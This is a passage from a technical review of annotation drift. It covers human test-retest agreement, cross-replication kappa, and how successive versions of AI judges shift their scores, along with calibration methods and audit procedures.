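Most of the disagreement between people in this experiment came from individuals labelling inconsistently. Two different people disagreed on 33.3% of labels, and the same person disagreed with their earlier labels on 25.8%. In the variance model described earlier, occasion noise, which includes any real changes of mind over the two weeks, makes up about 77% of the system noise. Stable differences between people make up the other 23%.

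Abercrombie and colleagues averaged the kappas across items, and the overall values imply a chance agreement of about two thirds. They probably used each text's own split of labels as the chance level. If so, the kappa between people has to be close to 0, and the kappa of 0.23 within a person is another estimate of the share of disagreement between people that comes from stable differences.

The researchers chose texts on which the original annotators had disagreed, so self-agreement on ordinary cases should be higher than 74.2%, and a team should not use that figure as a general test-retest floor. But a team that re-labels only its disputed cases should expect perhaps a quarter of the labels to change even without drift.

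The paper also proposes reading the two kinds of agreement together. If annotators agree with their own earlier labels but not with each other, they probably hold different, stable views. If they agree with neither, the item is ambiguous or the work is careless. The paper describes agreement with each other but not with their own earlier labels as unlikely, unless there are systematic errors or a whole population's values change, such as after the #MeToo movement. A shared drift in a team's standard would produce this last pattern, which appeared in only 9% of the texts.

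The experiment did not confirm this scheme. Two researchers classified the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their agreement ranged from 0.47 on one task to 0.02 on another. Their categories also did not predict either kind of agreement.

### Memory and the choice of interval

An annotator who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it without judging the item again, which makes the labels look more stable than they are. Suppose an annotator would give the same label 75% of the time when judging afresh, but remembers 40% of the earlier answers and copies them. The observed self-agreement is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 85%. Copying also reduces the measured drift. If the annotator's standard has shifted by 10 percentage points, the shift affects only the 60% of items they judge afresh, so the observed shift is 6 points.

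Over a longer interval, people are more likely to forget their earlier labels, but their standards are also more likely to change. Two papers in the review by Abercrombie and colleagues compared intervals. One, on matching words between languages, used gaps of one week, two weeks and a month. The other, on rating the strength of sentiment, used gaps from a few minutes to a few days. In both, self-agreement fell as the interval grew, which could be due to fading memory, changing standards or both. Comparing the number of switches into and out of a category helps to distinguish these causes, because forgetting should not favour either direction on a representative set of items.

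Memory of earlier labels has little effect when months pass between labellings. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) annotated three Sumerian myths three times each, with five weeks to ten months between readings, dividing each myth into segments and giving each segment one of seven functions, such as "contact", "disruption" or "return". The kappas for the three myths were 0.73, 0.66 and 0.47 for where segments began, but only 0.29, 0.20 and 0.17 for the functions.

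The same person made both kinds of judgement about the same texts on the same occasions, so the time between readings cannot by itself explain the difference. The scheme may explain part of it, because it listed the functions by name without defining them, which left a lot to reinterpret at each reading. Kappa also counts near misses as full disagreements. In *Inanna's Descent*, two readings started the same function one passage apart 30 times, when chance would produce about 12. Shvets designed this test after noticing the pattern, so it needs confirmation on new data.

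Shvets did not repeat any reading after a short interval, so the low kappas could reflect momentary uncertainty, a change of interpretation over months, or both. A team with three or more readings can compare the agreement between each pair. Momentary uncertainty would produce similar agreement at every interval, while a gradual change of interpretation would make the first and last readings agree least.

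Shvets suggests that stable boundaries with unstable labels could identify genuine human annotation, because the AI models in the study did not consistently show the gap between the two. One annotator is not enough to establish that, and on one myth Google's Gemini had a gap of 0.29, almost the same as Shvets's 0.30.

### Hidden repeats and a jump between batches

Hiding repeated items among new ones reduces the effect of memory without weeks of waiting. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of annoying passages, two annotators, A1 and A2, judged 1,000 uses of "rather than" from research papers in two batches of 500. In each batch, 40 items from early in the annotator's order appeared again later under new identifiers. The items were in random order, and the annotators could not see which papers they came from.

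A1 kept 61 of 80 labels on the repeats and switched into and out of "annoying" almost equally often. A2 kept 67, with two switches into "annoying" and none out. Most of the other changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". Neither annotator's switches are evidence of a directional shift by McNemar's test, but A2's rate of "annoying" labels on 2026 papers rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between batches.

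The repeats and the random order can help to explain such a rise, because each possible cause would leave a different pattern:

| Cause of a higher rate in the second batch | Rate within each batch | Items repeated within a batch | First-batch items repeated in the second batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's standard changes gradually | Rises | More switches in than out | More switches in than out |
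| Annotator's standard jumps between batches | Flat | Balanced | More switches in than out |
| Second batch contains different cases | Flat | Balanced | Balanced |

The column for the rate within each batch is informative because the items were in random order. Otherwise, the rate could rise just because the more annoying items came later. The repeats add little to the evidence from A2's flat rate within each batch, because a shift of four or five points could easily go undetected in 80 items with two switches.

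The last column would distinguish a jump in the standard from a change in the cases, but the study repeated items only within a batch. Its sampling partly separates the two. The 5.6% and 10.0% rates cover only random samples of 2026 papers, so they are unaffected by the second batch's larger share of 2026 papers (about 80%, compared with 70% in the first), which would raise the overall rate. Those samples had nearly the same composition in both batches, and any remaining difference in the cases would be due to chance.

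Chance could still explain the difference. The percentages correspond to about 14 of 252 items and 40 of 400, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 to 8.5 percentage points. A1's rate on the same items was steady, at 11.5% and 11.6%, but that is only weak evidence that the batches were equally annoying, because A1 and A2 rarely agreed on which uses were annoying (kappa 0.18).

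Repeating 40 first-batch items in the second batch would not have been enough to reliably detect a shift of 4.4 points, which would add only about two "annoying" labels. If 8% of the labels switched, counting both directions together, the team would need about 320 repeats to detect that shift with 80% power.

The annotators later labelled another set, which included 180 uses from other 2026 papers. A2 found 5.0% of these annoying, close to the rate in the first batch, and A1 found 17.9% annoying. This fits a temporary batch effect for A2 and growing sensitivity for A1, who had reported becoming more alert to the phrase. But the set also included many uses written by AI models, which might have changed how the annotators judged the rest.

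### Cross-replication kappa

Self-agreement shows how much individuals vary, but it can't show what happens when a team replaces them. For that, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability An Empirical Approach to Interpreting Inter-rater Reliability*, extended Cohen's kappa to compare two pools that have labelled the same items. Suppose pool X gives each of n items R labels and pool Y gives each S labels. Cross-replication kappa is

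κₓ = 1 − dₒ / dₑ

dₒ = (1 / nRS) Σᵢ Σᵣ Σₛ D(xᵣᵢ, yₛᵢ)

dₑ = (1 / n²RS) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σᵣ Σₛ D(xᵣᵢ, yₛⱼ)

Here xᵣᵢ is the r-th label that pool X gave item i, and yₛᵢ is the s-th label that pool Y gave it. For categories, D is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they differ. For numerical scores, it is the squared difference. The observed disagreement, dₒ, compares every label from one pool with every label from the other on the same item. The expected disagreement, dₑ, compares every label from one pool with every label from the other, whether or not they are for the same item. When each pool gives one categorical label per item, κₓ is Cohen's kappa.

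If items have different numbers of labels, the formula for dₒ averages the disagreement within each item, then weights the items by their total number of labels from both pools. If some people belong to both pools, the team should exclude pairs in which both labels come from the same person. People usually agree more with their own labels than with other people's, so including these pairs would make the pools look too similar.

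A low κₓ may mean only that the task is noisy. Wong and colleagues therefore divide it by the geometric mean of the agreement within each pool:

normalised κₓ = κₓ / √(IRR_X × IRR_Y)

Inter-rater reliability (IRR) is the chance-corrected agreement among the annotators in one pool. If a task has an IRR of 0.3 and a second pool repeats it perfectly, κₓ will be about 0.3 and the normalised value about 1. The formula adapts a 1904 correction by the psychologist Charles Spearman, which estimates how strongly two quantities would correlate without measurement error. So the normalised value can be read as an approximate correlation between the two pools' average labels, with the noise within each pool removed.

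Wong and colleagues applied the method to about four million judgements of facial expressions in videos, from annotators in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. The normalised values correlated at 0.99 with Spearman's estimates. This supports the interpretation, though both measures could be wrong in the same way if annotators' errors were not independent. The cities also differ in ways other than culture, such as average pay, which was $12 an hour in Mexico City, $20 in Budapest and $14 in Kuala Lumpur. A low value for two cities would show that their pools judged the videos differently, but not why.

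### Two equally consistent pools with different standards

Suppose two pools of annotators label the same 1,000 chatbot replies for personalised medical advice. Of these, 400 are clear violations, 400 are clearly compliant, 100 are about doses and 100 are about blood tests. Pool X treats the replies about doses as violations and those about blood tests as compliant. Pool Y does the reverse. Each annotator independently departs from their pool's standard on 10% of the replies of each kind.

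1. Within either pool, two annotators agree on 82% of replies. Each pool marks 50% of replies as violations, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.64.
2. Across the pools, an annotator from X and one from Y agree on 82% of the 800 clear replies but only 18% of the other 200. Overall, they agree on 69.2%.
3. Chance agreement across the pools is also 0.50, so κₓ is (0.692 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.38.
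4. Dividing by 0.64 gives a normalised κₓ of 0.60.

Pools X and Y have the same label rate and the same internal agreement, so a manager could not tell from either figure that replacing X with Y reverses the label the standard assigns to a fifth of the replies. The normalised value of 0.60 equals the correlation between the two standards when annotators' errors are excluded.

A difference in severity can produce a similar value. If pool X passed all 200 disputed replies and pool Y marked them all, the label rates would be 42% and 58%, and normalised κₓ would be 0.63, slightly higher than before because κₓ, like Cohen's kappa, partly discounts a difference in label rates. A team should therefore report the label rates too, preferably for each kind of reply.

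Sampling error can push the normalised value below or above 1 even if the pools have the same standard. To check for a real difference, a team can randomly reassign the annotators to two pools many times, recalculate the value each time, and see how often it is at least as low as the original. With only a few annotators per pool, there are few distinct ways to reassign them, and the test has little power.

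### Repeating a data collection at a later date

Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, argue that researchers should routinely repeat data collections, because a single collection cannot show whether its labels would be the same at another time. They tested their approach on nine existing annotation tasks that researchers had repeated at various intervals, some with similar annotators and some with differently qualified ones. The tasks used tweets, search results, product reviews, news broadcasts and videos of facial expressions.

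Their approach produces a scorecard for each task, with one set of measures for a single collection and another for stability across repetitions. For a single collection, they calculate Krippendorff's alpha and the spread of the labels on each item. For categories, the spread runs from 0, when all annotators choose the same category, to 1, when the labels divide evenly. This spread, like the entropy of a panel's verdicts, can stay the same when the majority reverses, so the measures across repetitions are also needed.

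Inel and colleagues also estimate how many annotators each item needs. They repeatedly select 3, 4, 5 or more annotators per item at random and look for the smallest number at which the standard deviation of alpha across selections is about 0.01 or less. This is useful when planning a repetition, because an alpha based on too few annotators could change simply because different people took part. But the number needed for a stable alpha may still be too low to detect a small change in the label rate.

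If a team repeats a task a year later with new annotators, both the pool and the date have changed. Suppose the original pool marked 20% of an anchor set as violations and the new pool marks 32% of the same set. The 12-point rise could come from stricter recruits, from a change that would have affected anyone labelling that year, or from a batch effect. Any changes to the training, pay or software could also have contributed. A normalised κₓ below 1 is ambiguous in the same way.

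Bringing back some of the original annotators helps to separate the change in their own labelling from the difference between pools. If they marked 20% the first time and now mark 24%, their labels have shifted by 4 points, and the new pool, at 32%, is 8 points stricter than they are on the same date. Other factors may affect both figures. The returning annotators have more experience than the newcomers, and remembering their earlier labels may have reduced their shift. They may also differ from the annotators who didn't return, since only 16 of the 30 crowdworkers in the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues completed both rounds of every task. The team also can't check whether the new pool would already have been 8 points stricter at the earlier date.

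If none of the original annotators are available, the team can recruit two new pools at random from the same source and have both label the anchor set at the same time. If the pools mark 26% and 38% of the items, pools can differ by 12 points even when they label at the same time, so the original rise is weak evidence of a change over time. If they mark 31% and 33%, ordinary variation between pools is a less likely explanation for the rise, but the team would still not know whether the standard had changed over the year or the recruitment source now supplied stricter people.

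## Frozen cases scored by successive versions of an AI judge

If the old version of an AI judge is still available, a team can have it and the new version label the same cases on the same day, whereas it can't bring back human annotators as they were a year ago. Neither version retains its earlier labels, so any difference between the two sets of labels comes from the change of version or from random variation between runs. The conclusions the team can draw from that difference still depend on the cases.

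### A test with only one correct answer

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

All 500 numbers were prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested the same versions on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every one composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that the models' default answer had changed and that none of the versions could really do the task.

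A revised version of the paper uses equal numbers of primes and composites, and GPT-4's accuracy on that set fell from 84% to 51%. Always giving the same answer would score 50%, so the March version must have recognised many of the composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with a factor below 30, which are the easiest to spot, and this may be why they found no ability to recognise composites.

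An anchor set that contains only violations has the same weakness. Suppose the old judge marks 90% of them as violations and the new one marks 60%. Interpreting this drop requires results on compliant replies too. If the share of compliant replies marked as violations has also fallen, from 30% to 6%, the new judge distinguishes the two kinds of reply about as well as the old one and has only become more lenient. If that share has risen from 30% to 60%, the new judge's labels contain no information about compliance.

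### Three version changes on 348 proposals

Zhang and Yang treat each version of a judge as a measuring instrument. They made a much more detailed comparison to test the common assumption that each new judge is harsher than the last. They used three pairs of models with public weights: Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Google's Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2. Public weights let a researcher record the exact revision of a model and run it unchanged, whereas a company can alter a hosted model without notice. The Qwen and Mistral updates kept the model the same size, while Gemma 4 is a new generation and slightly larger than Gemma 3.

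The judges scored 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions. Human reviewers had rated the soundness of each submission and identified weaknesses. The anchor set contained 48 of the proposals: 12 clean, 12 with known flaws and 24 ordinary. The other 300 formed a pool for checking whether the anchor results held more widely.

Zhang and Yang preregistered the study in six stages. Before collecting any scores for a stage, they fixed its prompts, settings and analysis code so they could not choose an analysis based on its result. They later made 17 amendments, which they documented before seeing the relevant outcomes. They also labelled each test as confirmatory or exploratory.

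### Changes of origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang describe the score that version v gives to case x as

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v)

Here z(x) is a list of the judge's assessments of the case on separate criteria, such as soundness, evidence and novelty. The weights w_v determine how much each criterion counts, and b_v is an offset added to the weighted total. The function g_v converts that sum into the reported score, and a higher sum always gives a higher score. A new version of the judge can change the weights, the offset or the function.

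If only the offset b changes (a change of origin), every case moves by the same amount before the conversion, and the cases stay in the same order.

Changing the weights w can change how cases rank. Suppose one proposal gets 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and another gets 4 and 8. If the old judge weights the two criteria equally, both proposals score 6. If the new judge gives soundness a weight of 0.3 and novelty 0.7, they score 5.2 and 6.8. No formula can compute the new scores from the old scores alone, because it would have to convert both 6s to the same number. Zhang and Yang prove that an order-preserving conversion exists when the new weights are a positive multiple of the old ones. If the cases are varied enough, any other change of weights reverses the order of some pairs.

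If g becomes almost flat, the scores lose resolution, meaning that very different totals receive nearly the same score. The judge may still describe a proposal's defects correctly, but its score no longer reflects them.

| Class of change | What changes | Signature | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Offset, b | Average moves, order stays the same | Calibrate old scores to the new scale |
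| Order | Weights, w | Cases change places by more than they do between runs of one version | Score the old cases again, or keep the old judge |
| Resolution | Conversion, g | Most cases receive the same score | Do not use the new judge |

Because z(x) is unobservable, the data can show which signatures are present but not the weights. A real update may have more than one signature.

### Leniency, improvement and collapse

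The table gives the main results. Changes in the average are in standard deviations (SD) of the scores, with 95% intervals in brackets. Separation is the gap between clean and flawed anchors. The pool figures come from 220 proposals for Qwen and Gemma and 300 for Mistral.

| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change on anchors | 0.31 more lenient (0.15 to 0.49) | 0.30 stricter (0.01 to 0.61) | 0.65 more lenient (0.34 to 0.96) |
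| Change on pool | 0.33 more lenient (0.24 to 0.43) | 0.11 stricter (−0.03 to 0.26) | 0.45 more lenient (0.29 to 0.62) |
| Separation, old and new | 1.88, 3.17 | 1.00, 3.92 | 0.73, 0.24 |
| Rank correlation between versions | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Rank correlation of each version with itself | 0.70, 0.68 | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.34, 0.76 |
| Turnover in the top 30% | 37% | 39% | 59% |

Two of the three new judges were more lenient, so newer judges are not always harsher. Three updates are too few to show which direction is more common. The evidence that Gemma became stricter is weak, because the interval on the pool includes zero and the result on the anchors is no longer significant after correcting for the 11 outcomes tested.

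The new Qwen and Gemma judges also separated clean from flawed proposals much better than the old ones. Gemma 4's scores correlated most strongly with the human reviewers' soundness ratings, at 0.59 compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. A large change in labels can therefore be an improvement, but scores from before and after it are still not comparable.

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score. Its average rose, but the main change was a loss of resolution in the final score rather than greater leniency. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, and when it listed defects without giving a score, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the clean ones.

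The fault depended on both the prompt and the task. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning increased the spread of the new version's scores on the anchors from 0.31 to 0.53 points, compared with 0.94 for the old version with the original wording. Changing the randomness of the model's output made little difference. When both Mistral versions reviewed 48 short computer programs, half of them with a deliberate bug, the new one was 0.79 SD more lenient but used the scale normally. Qwen's shift towards leniency on proposals did not clearly appear on the programs. Teams therefore need to check a new version with their own prompt on the kind of cases they score.

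### How much reordering is noise

The rank correlation in the table is Kendall's τ. It is the share of case pairs that two sets of scores put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. If ties are ignored, the τ of 0.61 between the two Qwen versions means that their scores put roughly one pair in five in opposite orders.

Much of that disagreement would occur without an update. Each judge scored the pool twice, which gives a test-retest floor, the share of pairs whose order changes when the same version scores them again. Each Qwen version reversed about 15% or 16% of pairs between its own runs, compared with nearly 20% between versions, so the update explains only a small part of the reordering. The old Gemma version reversed about 15% of pairs between its own runs and the new one 9%, compared with 25% between versions, so the update had a much larger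 effect for Gemma.

Correcting for this noise, as normalised cross-replication kappa does, gives correlations between versions of about 0.88 for Qwen, 0.67 for Gemma and 0.35 for Mistral. The correction is not exact for Kendall's τ.

Turnover in the top 30% matters to anyone who uses a judge to select cases. If the new version chose at random, 70% of the selection would change. Running the same version twice changed 24% and 29% of the selection for the two Qwen versions, 24% and 11% for Gemma, and 38% and 3% for Mistral. Zhang and Yang calculate that, compared with the average of each model's two figures, the update added 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

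Those increases imply a turnover between versions of about 38%, 52% and 34%, which does not match the table for Gemma or Mistral. The two analyses probably used different runs or sets of proposals, or broke ties differently. With Gemma, the update adds at least 20 points on either figure. With Mistral, the choice of figure matters a great deal, but neither is very informative because 93% of proposals have the same score, so the rule for breaking ties determines most of the top 30%. The 3% turnover between runs of the new version is low for the same reason and does not mean that its choices were reliable.

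### Why recalibration did not restore individual scores

A team that changes judges would usually prefer to convert its old scores to the new scale than to score every case again. Zhang and Yang tested the simplest conversion, a straight line:

new score = γ × old score + δ

They fitted the line to 24 anchors and required it to remove at least two thirds of the average gap on other proposals. The line instead widened the gap for both Qwen and Gemma. The choice of anchors was part of the problem, because Gemma 3 had scored them all between 6 and 8. That range was too narrow to estimate γ, and the fitted value was an implausible 2.5.

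They then fitted the line to random samples from the pool. With 80 proposals, the typical line removed 81% of the average gap for Qwen, and 77% of the samples met the two-thirds requirement, compared with 23% for Gemma.

Even after recalibration with a line fitted to the whole pool, the differences between individual proposals' old and new scores varied almost as much as before. Their standard deviation fell from 1.14 to 1.06 points for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma.

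This failure has a different explanation for each judge. Zhang and Yang repeated the scoring and compared the differences between versions on individual proposals with those from the first scoring. For Qwen, the correlation was only 0.25, so about three quarters of the variance in these differences was noise, which no conversion could remove. For Gemma, it was 0.81, so the two versions really disagreed about particular proposals.

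Gemma 4 was 0.80 SD stricter than Gemma 3 on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 SD more lenient on the third they had rated highest. A constant offset cannot represent this reversal, but a line with a slope above 1 can, because it lowers low scores and raises high ones. The reversal therefore doesn't rule out every global conversion, as Zhang and Yang suggest it does. The better evidence that the two versions rank proposals differently is that the fitted line removed so little of the difference between their scores, even though that difference was reproducible.

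An order-preserving conversion of scores can't change which cases are in the top 30%. A team that selects by rank and wants the new judge's choices has to rescore the cases with the new judge. Recalibration can still help a team that uses a fixed threshold, such as accepting every proposal that scores at least 6.

### Identical facts, placebos and equivalence bounds

Two versions of a judge might apply the same standard but score a proposal differently because they have different information. The newer one might have information the older one lacks, such as the published paper behind a proposal or the fact that a proposed method does not work. Zhang and Yang tested this explanation by giving both versions the same packet of facts about each proposal. If different information had caused the gap between their scores, the packet should have narrowed it.

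Adding text to a prompt can change a score, whatever the text says. The researchers therefore also gave the judges placebo packets, which had the same form as the real ones but contained only general statements. For one proposal, the real packet named the algorithm that the applicants would modify, while the placebo explained what reinforcement learning is.

| Gap between versions (SD) | No packet | Real facts | Placebo facts |
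|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Gemma | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The placebo's irrelevant statements narrowed the gap for Qwen more than the real facts did, so the content of the packets probably had little to do with the fall from 0.32 to 0.24. Without the placebo, that fall could have looked like evidence that knowledge explained a quarter of the gap. The placebo result also shows that the size of a version shift can depend on the layout of the prompt.

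The real facts narrowed the gap by an average of 0.06 SD over the 128 proposals in both comparisons, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.16. The effect was not significantly different from zero, but showing that it was negligible requires an equivalence test. The researcher chooses a margin, Δ, and tests the hypotheses that the true effect is at least Δ and that it is at most −Δ. Rejecting both at the 5% level supports concluding that the effect lies between −Δ and Δ. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval fits within that range gives the same answer.

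The smallest margin that passes for the fact packets is 0.143 SD. Zhang and Yang calculated this margin from the data instead of deciding beforehand which effects would be too small to matter, so they call it an exclusion bound and do not claim to show equivalence. The original gap was about 0.3 SD, so an effect just inside the bound would still close nearly half of it.

The packets were also a weak test of whether relevant knowledge matters. An AI model wrote them, and the researchers filtered out facts that implied a judgement, so the packets covered only about 5% of the weaknesses that reviewers had identified. The researchers also tried short lists of defects, which covered 29%. In an exploratory comparison, a proposal's own list narrowed the gap by 0.21 SD more than a list from another proposal did. A preregistered replication with Mistral gave −0.08 SD, which the researchers treat as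 a failure to replicate in their main text. But the 95% interval (−0.49 to 0.33) includes the original estimate, and in their appendix they describe such a wide result as inconclusive.

### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose having both versions score a small anchor set before the new judge scores anything important. This takes about 200 calls to the models. The team then asks three questions in order:

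1. Has the score collapsed? If the new judge gives more than half the cases the same score, or separates clean from flawed anchors by less than 0.30 SD, the team should not use it.
2. Has the order changed? If the rank correlation between versions is lower than each version's correlation with itself, the team should score the old cases again or keep the old judge.
3. Has only the origin moved? If the versions fall on different sides of the acceptance threshold for more than 10% of anchors, the team should calibrate.

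They formalised these thresholds after collecting much of their data, so success on the original three updates is not independent evidence. They then fixed the thresholds and tried them on two pairs of hosted models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 0.42 SD more lenient than V4 Flash, though V4 Flash is a cheaper, weaker model from the same generation, not an earlier version. In both cases, the new judge still separated clean from flawed proposals well, and the rule recommended calibration.

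The researchers checked this recommendation for the OpenAI pair by having both models score 220 proposals from the pool. The two versions made different acceptance decisions on 33% of them. Calibration with the anchors reduced this to 19%, though the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. They did not run the check for DeepSeek.

These trials did not test the second question. The rule the researchers fixed for the hosted models covered collapse and acceptance decisions, but not order. On the anchors, the rank correlation between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 was 0.85, while the versions' correlations with themselves were 0.89 and 0.92. Under the second question as written, the team would have had to score its old cases again rather than calibrate. The same would apply to Qwen, whose change Zhang and Yang class as mainly one of origin. The second question needs to allow for sampling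 error and set a minimum fall in the correlation that is worth acting on.

A small audit is also imprecise near its thresholds. The two OpenAI models disagreed about accepting 6 of the 48 anchors (12.5%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 25%). The researchers recommend checking borderline results on a larger sample. In their simulations, about 24 anchors were enough to diagnose the two healthy open-weight pairs correctly, provided the set included both clean and flawed cases.

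Scores can also shift by a different amount on anchors than on ordinary cases. Gemma's shift was larger on the anchors (0.30 SD) than on the pool (0.11 SD), while the OpenAI pair's was smaller (0.45 SD, compared with 0.73 SD). Zhang and Yang's study is a preprint, and they acknowledge that the audit still needs a field test on a judge change they did not choose.

### Essay scores and pairwise verdicts

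*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a preregistered preprint on another subject, also reports large shifts in both directions. Hosted judges gave scores from 0 to 1,000 to the same 977 Brazilian practice essays, which already had human scores.

| Change of judge | Change in average score | Correlation with human scores, old and new |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51, 0.51 |
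| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51, 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55, 0.56 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47, 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50, 0.53 |

All five shifts were too large to be due to chance. Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much stricter in the next, so a team could not have predicted the second change from the first. The correlations hardly changed, because a constant offset does not affect a correlation.

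Sunkavalli had predicted that weighted kappa between judge and human would also stay the same, and chose an equivalence margin of 0.02 before collecting the data. None of the five updates met that margin, and kappa clearly changed in four. Monitoring kappa would therefore have revealed most of these updates, but not the direction of the shift.

Calibration had the same limitation as in Zhang and Yang's study. Setting each version's offset with 100 human-scored essays removed the false 133-point decline on average, though a typical sample left an error of about 7 points in either direction. But across all the judges, calibration only reduced the typical error on an individual essay from 191 points to 160.

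Comparing two answers may be less sensitive to a change of judge than scoring one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) predicted this, and a judge that becomes uniformly stricter may still prefer the same answer. But individual comparisons can be very noisy. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), running the same judge again changed 21.2% of the outcomes on individual prompts, although the overall result moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. Using a different judge moved the overall result by up to four points. The study compared two models of nearly equal strength, which makes such reversals especially likely.

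In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 series as judges on four datasets, mostly of pairwise comparisons. They applied McNemar's test to each adjacent pair of judges. After correction for 18 tests, only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next was significant, on two of the datasets, with accuracy rising from 46.3% to 61.7% on one of them. That step was a change in model size, whereas the successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points on the pairwise datasets, and no difference was significant.

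Similar accuracy does not show that the MiniMax releases applied the same standard. If an update corrected 10% of verdicts and made another 10% wrong, accuracy would stay the same even though a fifth of the verdicts had changed. One of the datasets, with 419 comparisons, was also too small to rule out modest shifts in accuracy. A more useful measure of drift would compare the share of verdicts that change between releases with the share that change between runs of one release.

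### Studies that hold something else fixed

Zhang and Yang cite two other studies as evidence that scores are unstable over time and across versions, but neither compares successive versions of a judge. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) collected 7,938 ratings from 63 human researchers in two waves, with one unchanging research idea among the AI-generated ones. This is direct evidence about human drift, but a single anchor has the same limitation as a set that contains only primes. If the anchor's score changes, it is unclear whether the raters shifted their whole scale or became better or worse at telling good ideas from bad.

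*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) keeps the judge fixed and changes the models whose responses it evaluates. Most of the judges had difficulty with responses from models newer than those they had trained on, but less difficulty with older responses. In the accounting identity, this is a change in the case mix. A team's labels may become less accurate as the chatbot changes, even if the team never updates its judge.

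In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three AI models use the same rubric to rate how exposed work tasks are to AI. The average rating differed by a factor of 3.6 between models, and agreement was as low as 57%. An analysis of US counties found a significant negative effect with some models' ratings and a positive but not significant effect with others. These results show what could happen if researchers replaced one model with another, but not how much a single model changes between versions. Zhang and Yang's data suggest that switching to a judge from another family is usually more disruptive than updating within a family. Switching families changed 40% to 77% of the top 30%, while updating within a family changed 34% to 52%.

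### Keeping a record of the old judge

All these comparisons need labels from the old version, and a company can withdraw a hosted model at any time. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider blocked access to Claude Sonnet 4 after the model had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones, so Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 can't be compared on the English essays.

A team that uses a hosted judge should have it label the anchors more than once while it is still available, and store the labels from each run with the exact prompt, settings and raw responses. With only one stored run, the team could compare the old labels with the new ones but could not measure how often the old judge's labels changed between runs.

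## Records of annotation campaigns without a fixed set

Many annotation teams label each case once and never return to it, but their software still logs who gave each label, when, and in which batch. If several people label every case, or if the cases come in random order, the log can rule out some explanations for a change in the labels. It can't replace an anchor set, because new cases arrive in every batch.

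Suppose annotators A and B both label every chatbot reply. In the first batch, each marks 20% of the replies as violations. In the seventh, A still marks 20%, but B marks 32%. They saw the same replies, so a worse chatbot should have raised both rates. Their standards have probably diverged, but the log doesn't show whose changed. B may have become stricter, or the replies may have become worse while A became more lenient. Or neither annotator may have changed, if B was always stricter about a kind of reply that was rare in the first batch. If both rates had risen from 20% to 32%, the log would not show whether both annotators had become stricter or the replies had changed.

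### Agreement that fell from 0.92 to 0.60

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) analyses the log of a campaign to label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana. Three students, all native speakers, labelled every tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They trained on 65 tweets, discussing their disagreements, and then labelled the rest in seven batches of 500.

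The researchers used Randolph's kappa, whose chance term doesn't depend on how common each label is. Kappa was 0.92 in Batch 1 and 0.60 in Batch 7, with the sharpest fall, from 0.82 to 0.64, between Batches 4 and 5. Over the whole campaign it was 0.76, which is "excellent" on the scale the researchers cite. Cumulative kappa changes slowly because it averages over every tweet so far. The published values imply that the 0.18 drop in Batch 5 lowered it by only about 0.04, so the paper's recommendation to report kappa for each batch is sensible.

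Most disagreements were between "negative" and "neutral", with 1,448 conflicting pairs of labels, against 420 for "positive" and "neutral". According to the paper's results section, confusion between "negative" and "neutral" grew in the later batches, but according to its discussion, this confusion was stable and disagreement rose across all pairs of labels. Growth at one boundary would suggest that the annotators had begun to read one rule differently, whereas a rise across all pairs would suggest carelessness. The paper compares raw counts, and the later period contained 28% more tweets, so the counts would have grown somewhat even at a constant rate of disagreement.

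### Run length, speed and difficulty

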